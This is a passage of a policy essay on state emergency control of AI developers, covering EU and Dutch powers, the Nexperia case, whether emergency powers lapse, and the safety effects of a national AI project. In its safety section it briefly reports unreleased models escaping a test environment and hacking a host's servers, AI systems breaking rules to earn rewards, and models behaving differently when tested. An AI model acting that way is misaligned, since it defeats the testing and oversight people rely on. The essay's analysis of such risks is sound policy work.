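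The second set is the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026. Once the Council has declared an emergency, the Commission can ask companies to put orders for scarce, crisis-relevant goods ahead of their other work. These requests resemble American rated orders, except that a company may decline. A company that accepts must give the order priority, and it gets some protection from claims by customers whose deliveries are delayed as a result.

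Neither set of rules would let the Commission commandeer cloud computing. The medical regulation defines countermeasures to include services needed to respond to a health threat, so the Commission could probably buy computing time for vaccine research if a cloud company agreed to a contract. Priority requests under the internal market rules cover goods, so the Commission could use one to ask a manufacturer to deliver servers sooner, but not to reserve time in a data centre.

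The EU's powers over chipmakers are stronger. In a chip shortage, the Chips Act of 2023 lets the Commission order certain factories that benefit from the Act to prioritize chips for critical sectors, such as health. This would do little to help a government get AI compute quickly, because the leading AI chips come mainly from Taiwan.

Member states can still requisition goods under their own powers, as France did with medical masks. A decree of 3 March 2020 requisitioned every stock of masks in the country, along with everything French factories would produce until the end of May. Those factories were making about 3.3 million masks a week. The government soon exempted most imports, because companies had little reason to bring in masks that the state would requisition.

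Foreign-owned companies were not exempt. One of the factories belonged to Medicom, a Canadian company. French authorities also blocked about four million masks that Mölnlycke, a Swedish company, was storing in Lyon, many of them meant for Italy and Spain. They released the masks after Sweden protested. France could take the masks because they were on its territory, but it still had to deal with allies who wanted them.

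### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

In 2025 the Netherlands used an old emergency-supply law on the technology company Nexperia. The case shows that a government can control a great deal through one order, though little of that control may work abroad. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its *Update on company developments* (2025) reports sales of more than 110 billion products a year. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

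On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time. The government said it acted because Zhang Xuezheng, chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia, was improperly moving money, technology and production assets to a foreign company. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* adds that Zhang owned that company. Officials feared that Europe would be unable to get Nexperia's chips in an emergency. The Act covers preparation for an emergency, so they did not have to show that one had begun.

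Some suspected American pressure because of the timing. The United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024, and the day before the Dutch order it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Karremans repeatedly denied acting under American pressure.

Karremans issued the order for one year but suspended it much sooner. While it was in force, Nexperia needed the government's permission to move parts of the company, dismiss executives or make certain other decisions. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that the minister could also block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips. Normal production could continue. The state acquired no shares, although the European Council on Foreign Relations' *When the chips are down* described the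 intervention as the government taking ownership.

The order went well beyond the Act's own examples, which include telling an owner to keep certain goods where they are or not to use them up. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) found nothing in the Act that explained the power to block or reverse decisions, and few criteria for using the Act. Wingtech challenged the intervention, so the case is better evidence that a government will extend an old supply law to intellectual property and staff than that courts will allow it.

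Meanwhile, other Nexperia directors had asked a specialised court in Amsterdam to investigate the company. On 7 October 2025 the court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. The government said it had no part in this decision. Wingtech lost control of Nexperia through ordinary company law, while the emergency order restricted what Nexperia could do.

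China had already responded on 4 October, when its commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain products. Nexperia made many of its components in Europe and sent them to China for finishing. The head of its Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) that about 70% of its shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan. The Dutch government had acted to prevent a shortage but helped to cause one, and The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reported that carmakers including Honda had to halt some production.

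China relented after President Trump met President Xi at the end of October, and on 9 November it announced exemptions for chips with civilian uses. Ten days later Karremans suspended his order, which had been in force for 50 days. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls China's measures "a show of goodwill". Nexperia still has to tell the minister when it moves equipment or knowledge between its sites.

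The suspension ended the minister's control, but Nexperia remained divided. Its Chinese units had stopped following instructions from headquarters in October 2025, and a Chinese court later froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reported. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia and set fines of up to €300 million for violations. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the court-appointed officials were looking for investors and had not decided whether to reduce Wingtech's stake.

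Both halves of the company are now replacing what they lost. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and the Chinese side has found local suppliers of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

### What a government can seize from a foreign developer

Like Nexperia, an AI developer can be spread across countries, with staff in one, data centres in several others and chips from Taiwan. Each part would give its host government something different.

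| What it seizes | What it gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre | Machines for its own software or for open-weight models | The developer's weights, unless it finds a usable copy |
| A copy of the weights | A model it can run without the developer's permission | Future versions, and perhaps engineers who know the system |
| A developer's local office | Records, and staff it can question or give orders to | Systems that colleagues abroad control |
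| A chip factory | Control over new chips and exports | Foreign machines, materials and technical support |

Machines are the easiest of these to hold, because nobody can move a data centre during a crisis. Weights are much easier to move. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the model in about 37 minutes (2.8 trillion × 8 ÷ 10 billion = 2,240 seconds). A developer that feared seizure could also encrypt its local copy, or delete it remotely and keep another in its home country. To get the weights, officials would need to act without warning and secure the machines before anyone abroad could lock them.

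Google DeepMind is a harder case because it is based in London but has an American owner. British ministers could use emergency regulations to give orders to its London staff. But if the model weights were on Google's machines in the United States, Google could cut off those employees' access, and the US government could order it to do so.

American orders have the opposite problem. The US government can threaten an American company's executives with penalties even if the company's machines are abroad, so it could order a developer to move work to the United States or delete weights from a foreign site. But the host government could order local staff to keep everything running, and its police could more easily enforce that order. The company might then have to break one country's law. Similarly, the Dutch court could threaten Wingtech with fines but could not make Nexperia's Chinese units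 obey headquarters.

Washington would still have the stronger position in a short emergency. Most of the leading developers and much of their compute are in the United States, and existing computers would keep working if Taiwan stopped exporting chips. Over several years, the United States would need new chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Those governments could restrict these exports if an American order cut off their hospitals or scientists from AI, as 3M had warned that other countries would keep their own masks at home.

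Woodward and Rogoyski write that when American export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. A pandemic order could have a similar effect without mentioning foreigners. If American agencies got priority on a busy model, a European health ministry might wait hours for answers it used to get in seconds.

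Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to run capable models on domestic machines. Open-weight models make local use possible, because a foreign government cannot switch off a copy that another state already holds. A small country would still lack the newest systems, which it could not afford to train. But a health ministry that had downloaded a good model before an outbreak, and had the machines to run it, would have little reason to seize a foreign company's data centre.

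## Whether emergency control ends with the emergency

The fifth premise, that state control of AI would outlast the pandemic, is likely to be true of only some kinds of control. After COVID-19, the US government gave up nearly all the control it had taken over companies, but it kept expelling migrants under a health order for a year after its own health officials had tried to end it.

### The ratchet thesis

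In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis it raised taxes, spent more and took new powers over business. According to the economics website Econlib's summary of the thesis, the government gave up much of its added power afterwards, but never all of it. Higgs called this a ratchet effect.

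In Higgs's explanation, the public demands action in a crisis, and officials prefer commands to taxes because commands hide the cost. The burden on a conscript or a company with a compulsory order never appears in the budget. When the crisis ends, the agencies and businesses that benefited defend the new arrangements, judges have often upheld them, and voters have grown used to them. Higgs gave most weight to voters' acceptance, because it makes the next expansion of government power easier.

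President Wilson, for example, took control of the railways in December 1917. Their owners got them back in March 1920, but under a law that gave federal regulators much more power over fares and finances. Legal powers can last longer still. President Roosevelt used a 1917 law on trade with the enemy as his basis for closing the banks in 1933, and in 1977 Congress adapted that law into the emergency statute that President Trump used for his tariffs.

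The main objection is that governments also grew without such crises. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who pointed out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also expanding before 1914. Tullock's *Government Spending* describes spending as level from 1790 to 1929, a period that includes the Civil War and the First World War, and concludes that economists do not really know why governments grew later.

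Higgs's defenders can reply that his thesis is about authority more than spending, though they also cite spending figures. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, the introduction to a symposium on *Crisis and Leviathan*, cites a rise in government outlays from 13.4% of the economy in 1950 to more than 36% in 2024. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million to 3 million over the same period, but the population more than doubled, so the number of federal employees per person fell. The ratchet seems to explain how particular powers survive better than it explains the size of government.

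### What lapsed after COVID-19

The COVID-19 controls on manufacturers ended quickly, and even the limits on mask exports lapsed in mid-2021, although Econlib gave reasons for pessimism. Congress voted to end the national emergency, and President Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to let the emergency expire.

These controls ended partly because hardly anyone gained from keeping them. The government had more ventilators than it needed, and manufacturers wanted their ordinary customers back. Most of the orders also had a built-in end, such as a quantity to deliver or an expiry date. By contrast, presidents kept renewing the national emergency declared after the 11 September 2001 attacks for more than two decades. That emergency helps the Pentagon call up reservists, and few voters notice it.

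### A health order that became a border policy

On 20 March 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a 1944 health law to let border agents expel migrants at once, without the usual chance to claim asylum. The policy became known as Title 42, after the part of the US Code that contains the law. Border agents carried out about 2.8 million expulsions under it, many involving people who had tried to cross more than once.

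In April 2022 the CDC decided that the order was no longer necessary and planned to end it in May. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana kept the order in force. In November a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled the order unlawful, but the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep it in force while considering whether states could defend it. Justice Gorsuch wrote in dissent that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis".

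Title 42 ended on 11 May 2023 with the public health emergency, and the Biden administration replaced it that day with a new restriction on asylum. The order had lasted because it had become useful for reducing border crossings, which its supporters wanted regardless of the number of infections.

The Biden administration also used the pandemic national emergency to justify a goal of its own, cancelling about $430 billion of student debt. The Supreme Court rejected the plan in June 2023, after the emergency had ended.

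An AI order could also outlast its emergency by gaining new supporters. Suppose officials restricted a model during an outbreak because it answered questions about viruses. By the end of the outbreak, the Pentagon might value the restriction because it kept the model from foreign rivals, and competing developers might quietly welcome it. An order to reserve computers for vaccine research would have fewer such supporters, unless another agency wanted the computers.

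### What the government kept

Operation Warp Speed did not survive as an organisation. The Biden administration dropped the name, and the military handed its role to the health department at the end of 2021. The department moved the work into its preparedness office, along with staff who knew how to buy vaccines and move supplies. The department also kept its new Defense Production Act office, and the CDC kept a national system for detecting viruses in sewage.

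Such capacities fade without funding. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although Warp Speed's first two successes had used that technology. Knowledge of how to run an emergency programme lasted best. It gives the government no new legal power but makes its existing powers easier to use.

### The states that took powers back

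Many US states cut back emergency powers during the pandemic. R Street Institute's *Checks Balances and Emergencies* (2021) describes how governments had accumulated more and more of these powers over the years. But by September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to a Kaiser Health News count. Ohio's legislature overrode the governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Pennsylvania's voters limited the governor's disaster declarations to 21 days unless the legislature agreed to extend them.

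This backlash was mostly against rules that people felt every day, such as closures and mask mandates. Congress did not similarly cut back the DPA, whose orders had applied to companies and their suppliers. An AI developer could therefore expect little public protest over a government order for computing time. Withdrawing a model that millions of people used at work would be much more like closing a school, and could provoke the same anger.

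### Emergency powers and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy's annual risk of erosion were 2%, for example, that increase would raise it to 3.5%.

The measure of democracy came from V-Dem, an institute in Gothenburg that collects ratings from more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney reported that the ratings showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. They compared periods with and without an emergency, accounting for other influences such as economic development and inequality. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), reported a 59% increase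 for the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how they did the analysis.

The study cannot show that emergencies cause the decline. A coup attempt or an insurgency may both lead a government to declare an emergency and damage democracy directly. Leaders who already plan to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step. The 2019 version compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse. *The would-be autocrats' toolkit* (van Lit and van Ham, 2025) studied published accounts of 44 episodes since 1990 in which elected leaders eroded democracy. It treats crises as conditions that help such leaders, who still choose whether to exploit them.

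The type of emergency seems to matter a great deal. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that at least 137 countries were under an emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014, and they consider it crucial to separate natural disasters from other causes. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, made this distinction for consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared over domestic man-made events were associated with democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

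If that pattern held in a pandemic, a natural outbreak would be less dangerous to democracy than an AI-assisted attack. But most natural disasters end much sooner than pandemics do, and none of these studies measured control over companies.

Legal safeguards also have limits. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Unlawful declarations were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because a stricter procedure has more rules that a government can break.

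V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, an early COVID-19 forecast, rated 48 countries as being at high risk of democratic decline. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, then examined how far governments' responses violated democratic standards. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports from V-Dem's data that 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier. Of the 44 states with major violations by July 2021, 30 were autocracies.

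*Democratic health in the corona pandemic* found a similar pattern in elections, with postponements common between March and June 2020 but less so afterwards. These figures suggest that many governments relaxed their restrictions while the virus was still spreading. But they are before-and-after comparisons, so they cannot show what would have happened without emergency powers.

Hungary was an exception. In March 2020 its parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no fixed end date. That law lasted only until June, but further emergencies followed. In May 2022, days before the pandemic emergency was due to expire, the government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine.

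### Shares without an exit

Government ownership is much harder to end than an emergency order, as the federal government's recent purchases of company shares show. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, put the portfolio at 40 companies in November 2026 and described the stakes as bids for control "without an exit strategy". That number includes deals announced but not completed. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* later put the count at 41, of which 15 had closed and four had closed in part.

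The government has strong reasons to keep its shares. It paid $8.9 billion for a stake in Intel that was worth roughly $41 billion in October, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, who said that selling everything would be a "losing financial decision". Doug Farrar, another former Biden official, thought that stakes in the AI supply chain could give a future president leverage to regulate the industry. A president from another party might therefore keep the shares but use them differently.

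The law does not require the government to sell either. Cato Institute's *The Government's Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation* argues that none of the statutes the administration has cited expressly allows it to buy shares, and that this could make the deals harder to unwind. Cato opposes government ownership in general, but its argument is plausible because a law authorising the purchases could also have said who must sell the shares and when. Instead, a Senate bill would authorise the Pentagon to buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries through 2037.

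The US government has given up company shares that it acquired in an emergency, but not always before the emergency ended. In the financial crisis of 2008, Congress authorised the government to buy shares in failing companies and created an inspector general to oversee the programme. The Treasury sold its last shares in General Motors in December 2013, more than four years after the carmaker's bankruptcy. During COVID-19, the Treasury took a stake in the trucking company YRC Worldwide, which it still held after the emergency, when the company, by then called Yellow, went bankrupt in August 2023.

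None of the 41 stakes came from a pandemic, so they are poor evidence that an outbreak would lead to government ownership. They do show how much lasting control a government can get without a majority stake. *The Trump administration's investments in corporate stocks raise fears of 'crony capitalism'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government a say over closing most of the company's plants until mid-2035.

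A September deal with Elmet, which makes metals for missiles, gives the Pentagon something close to a permanent allocation order. Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* reports that the Pentagon can reserve all the capacity of the projects it funds, even when no emergency has been declared. If a data-centre company took money on the same terms during a pandemic, the government would still have first claim on its machines years later. The administration has already shown interest in AI companies. Early in December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* relayed a report that President Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia.

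### Which controls over AI would end

Lighter controls can outlast heavier ones. A reporting duty can continue indefinitely because it costs the government little, while an order requiring a company to supply computing time ends once the company has supplied it.

| Degree of control | What ends it if nobody acts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to report | Nothing, unless the order sets a date | The reports, and officials who understand them |
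| Priority | Delivery of what the government ordered | Little beyond a business relationship |
| Allocation | The order's expiry date, if it has one | The developer's lost training time |
| Restriction | Nothing, if it applies "until further notice" | New safeguards and promises to officials |
| Direction | Delivery of the product | The changed model |
| Ownership | Nothing | Shares, vetoes or a copy of the weights |

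Expiry dates offer limited protection because the government can renew a restriction, as it repeatedly did with its limits on mask exports. But renewal forces officials to decide again and give a reason. When a restriction has no end date, the company has to make the case for lifting it. Even a short restriction can have lasting effects, as when Anthropic's promises to government testers remained in place after the export order of June 2026 ended.

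Model weights are the hardest thing for a government to give back, because it could return them and still keep a copy that works just as well. By contrast, Wilson's government could no longer run the trains after it returned the railways. Even a very large model fits on a single portable drive, so an inspector who watched officials erase one copy could not rule out another.

A copied model could also lose commercial value quickly as developers release better ones, but its abilities do not decline. A model that can help a trained biologist make a virus in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2036, when the officials who promised to guard it may have left.

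Staff are a smaller problem. Officials who had spent a year running a frontier model would keep their skills after the pandemic, which would make it easier for the next administration to take control of a developer. Some of that expertise would be useful for ordinary oversight, and many of the officials would probably leave for better-paid jobs in the industry unless the government kept a laboratory for them to work in.

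How a government gets access to a model in the first weeks of an emergency largely determines whether it can give up control later. If its scientists use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can close their accounts when the contract or order ends. If the government takes a copy, it will still be able to use the model after the emergency, even if it no longer has the right to.

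## What state control would mean for AI safety

State control would probably make a frontier model harder to steal and easier to stop, but it could also leave nobody outside the government able to tell whether the model was dangerous. Whether it would improve safety overall depends on how much control the state takes and on the type of danger. One danger is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, such as making a pathogen. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop it.

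Most writers have considered only the strongest form of state control, a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as capable people. Few had a pandemic in mind, and only some of their arguments apply to weaker controls.

### Theft, racing and the power to stop

Aschenbrenner's main safety argument for government control was that AI developers protected their secrets so badly that foreign spies could steal a model's weights, and that only a government could provide the vetting and physical security to stop them. A thief can remove a model's safeguards. Theft would also erase the American lead, part of which Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work at the critical moment. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation study, which found that companies may be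 unable to keep out well-resourced states without government help.

In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on security. But foreign states would also have more reason to attack it, and might start sooner. It might also employ more people. If three developers each trusted 100 people with their weights and a national project trusted 1,000, a spy would have more than three times as many people to try to recruit under the national project. The government could instead set strict security standards for several companies or provide the security itself. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports some state control, but not necessarily ownership.

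Commercial competition is another reason for state control. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it. A single project would end the race between American companies, though Forethought points out that teams inside it might still compete. Rivalry also helps safety in some ways, because companies look for flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible.

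A national project could apply one set of rules for stopping dangerous work, and no competitor would gain from a pause. But if the government had set up the project to beat China, it might find a pause politically difficult even with a comfortable lead. The decision to pause would also depend on the judgement of whoever had the power to make it. In September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware.

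Officials also have secret knowledge about hostile weapons programmes, so they could test whether a model supplies the particular step that a known group is missing. A company could not do this alone. The testing requires security clearances for a few testers, but the company can stay private. Employees also need a way to warn the government. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, employees think a new system threatens national security but do not know whom in government to tell. They recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise such a threat.

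### Jennings's case for public ownership

Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company, made a broader case for state control in a 2023 Politico essay, republished by Portside as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. He wanted the government to nationalize "key parts of AI", meaning the most advanced models. His main reason was that nobody can predict what these systems will do.

Jennings's example came from 2014, when a colleague showed their image-recognition system a photograph of his young son. Out of 14,000 faces, the system picked the boy's father as the third-closest match, although nobody had trained it to spot family resemblance. The engineer who had written the algorithm could not explain how. Jennings concluded that transparency rules would achieve little and that Congress would be too slow to write good safeguards. He wrote that leaving AI to large companies would be like President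 Truman handing nuclear bombs to Westinghouse. He proposed a "Humane AI Commission", run by AI experts, with state powers to steer the technology.

Unpredictability is a good reason for caution, but the state would understand the system no better than its previous owner did. Jennings had little faith in politicians' grasp of AI, and recalled a member of Congress who thought it was a fad. His commission of experts would partly answer this objection if the experts could overrule the politicians. His historical example is weaker. He claimed that President Roosevelt temporarily nationalized parts of General Motors during the Second World War, but the government mostly paid the company to make weapons under contract.

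Nuclear energy offers a better test of public ownership. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's nuclear plants and laboratories, and private firms ran many of them. OODA Loop, a technology news site, relays the view that the commission's history is a warning against nationalization. The commission's most relevant failing for AI safety was a conflict of interest, because Congress had made it responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1974 Congress gave the safety work to a separate regulator.

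R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* draws a lesson from airline regulation. In the late 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn took over the board that set airline routes and fares, found that it served the airlines more than passengers, and helped abolish it. That example shows how companies can capture a regulator, but it concerns prices, and the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate aircraft safety.

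### An international race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Advocates of such a project say the United States must build superintelligence before China does, because the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the first country would gain this advantage, and conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous.

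If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The United States could reduce this risk only by letting the rival keep up, perhaps through espionage, but would then have no safe lead. An advance fast enough to give one country a decisive advantage would also leave engineers very little time to develop ways to control the system. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would be so powerful can reject these conclusions, but also has less reason to want a race.

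Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Suppose a country thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. It does better by holding back when

10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The scores are illustrative, and a larger prize for racing alone would change the result. If that prize were 9, the country would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival. If it were above 10, the country would race whatever it expected the rival to do. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much winning alone would be worth after allowing for the risks of war and loss of control.

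In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But the three researchers think an attack would be more likely if the target's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, and they still treat racing as a serious danger. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

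A pandemic order for computing power is very different from a superintelligence project, but a foreign government might struggle to tell them apart. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace of whether its machines were doing permitted or forbidden work. If the US government gathered many large clusters under emergency orders, China would have only Washington's word that they were being used to design vaccines. The US government could reassure other countries by publishing the research and inviting foreign scientists to take part, as the COVID-19 computing consortium did in 2020.

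### Secrecy, expertise and military priorities

Government control would probably make AI research more secret, and secrecy would shut out people who find problems. In 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent testing group, published its own investigation, which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training. A classified project might have kept both the attack and the investigation secret. Some secrecy is sensible in biology, because publicly describing a flaw could help an attacker. The government could give security clearances to outside researchers, but it would then decide who could criticize its work.

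Officials would also find it hard to recruit people who can judge the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that GAO or the inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, have enough technical knowledge. Ordinary AI credentials might not be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. A government project could hire safety researchers from the developers, but if it hired most of them, few would remain outside to check its work.

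Military priorities could push safety aside in a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress. The scientists who formally advised on using the bomb had no binding vote. Private AI developers can at least refuse the military. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katherine Mulligan, said in March 2026 that the company's contracts would not oblige it to give the Defense Department an AGI: "We control which models we deploy." Nationalization would remove this power to refuse, though it helps safety only if companies use it to block unsafe deployments.

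Forethought found it "very unclear" whether one AI project would be better than several. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively judged a single project worse overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They thought a single project would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because China would probably speed up in response.

### Models that answer dangerous questions

To develop countermeasures, a government might need a model that is less safe for the general public. Vaccine scientists ask many of the questions an attacker would, so the usual safeguards hinder their work. The practical problem is giving the answers to scientists but not to everyone else.

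The risk that an account with unrestricted access will fall into the wrong hands grows with the number of accounts. Suppose that each account has a 0.1% chance of doing so per year. With 50 accounts, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 5% (1 − 0.999^50). With 2,000 accounts, it is about 86%. In an emergency, officials would want to give accounts to every laboratory that might help.

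Checking that users are genuine scientists would not remove the danger. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. If the model stayed on the developer's servers, the developer could record questions and close accounts. Confidential research would then need to be protected from the developer's staff, which may be one reason officials would prefer a copy. If the government made its own unrestricted copy, it would have to record questions and close accounts itself.

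### What could take the place of vaccine trials

Operation Warp Speed could safely make vaccines before the trials had finished, because unused doses harm nobody. An AI programme could likewise prepare data centres and train staff before a model passed its tests, but running the model inside the laboratory might already be dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a thief could steal a model's weights, or staff could misuse the model, before any public release. A sufficiently capable model might also escape its developers' control during training.

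Legal protection could also make developers less careful. PREP Act immunity reduces what a company stands to lose from an ordinary mistake. Vaccine makers still ran large trials, but the FDA would not have authorised their products otherwise. Emergent's ruined doses show that a company can work carelessly under government supervision, although there is no evidence that immunity was the cause. For AI developers, immunity would remove one reason to be careful, and no AI regulator has the FDA's power to refuse to authorise a product.

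The FDA could resist political pressure in 2020 partly because it had legal authority to withhold approval. Others also made resisting easier. In September nine vaccine makers publicly promised to wait for adequate trial results. In December the agency's outside advisers debated Pfizer's data in an open meeting and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks.

No American institution can yet fill that role for a frontier model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but cannot block a release. Neither METR nor the outside auditors in September's White House accord have legal powers. A health department could therefore have to judge the models it was paying for, despite having little experience of testing AI.

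Giving one of these bodies the FDA's authority would solve only part of the problem, because AI tests provide weaker guarantees than vaccine trials. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine and none suffers a particular injury, statisticians can be 95% confident that the injury affects fewer than about one recipient in 5,000 (3 ÷ 15,000), assuming future patients resemble the volunteers. But even if a model gives 15,000 harmless answers in testing, an attacker may still find the unusual question that gets a harmful one. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

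A government in a hurry could still copy some features of the vaccine programme. It could name an outside testing body before work began, give that body a veto over access, and publish as much of its reasoning as security allowed. The health department could judge whether a model was useful for medicine and leave the testers to judge whether it was dangerous.

### How to make a central project safer

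Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should centralize AGI development, but proposes seven safety features in case one does. They are reporting channels, rules for pausing, an expert board, separate audit and risk teams, a unit to plan for crises with rival states, research on verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to automate AI research.

Under the proposal, any technician who sees a severe and imminent danger can pause a training run. The technician must then justify the decision, perhaps within an hour, and more senior people must approve a longer pause. The president can also order a pause, but the board decides whether work may resume. Before the board decides, the engineers must present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe.

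Similar checks would take place before training began, before staff used the finished model, and whenever the model gained new permissions. At each check, work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By contrast, the board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department may reject.

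This design faces two main objections. Someone could sabotage the project by using the right to stop work, which is why long pauses need senior approval. Also, nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following the rules would therefore delay AGI. Under pressure to win a race or end an outbreak, leaders might lower the standard until the engineers could meet it.

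A pandemic would be a bad time to create such a board, because Congress would have to pass a law and the president would have to find and appoint the members. The government could adopt the right to stop work and a protected channel for dissent much faster by writing them into a contract or an agency order. It could set up the rest before any emergency. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI and called for formal response plans.

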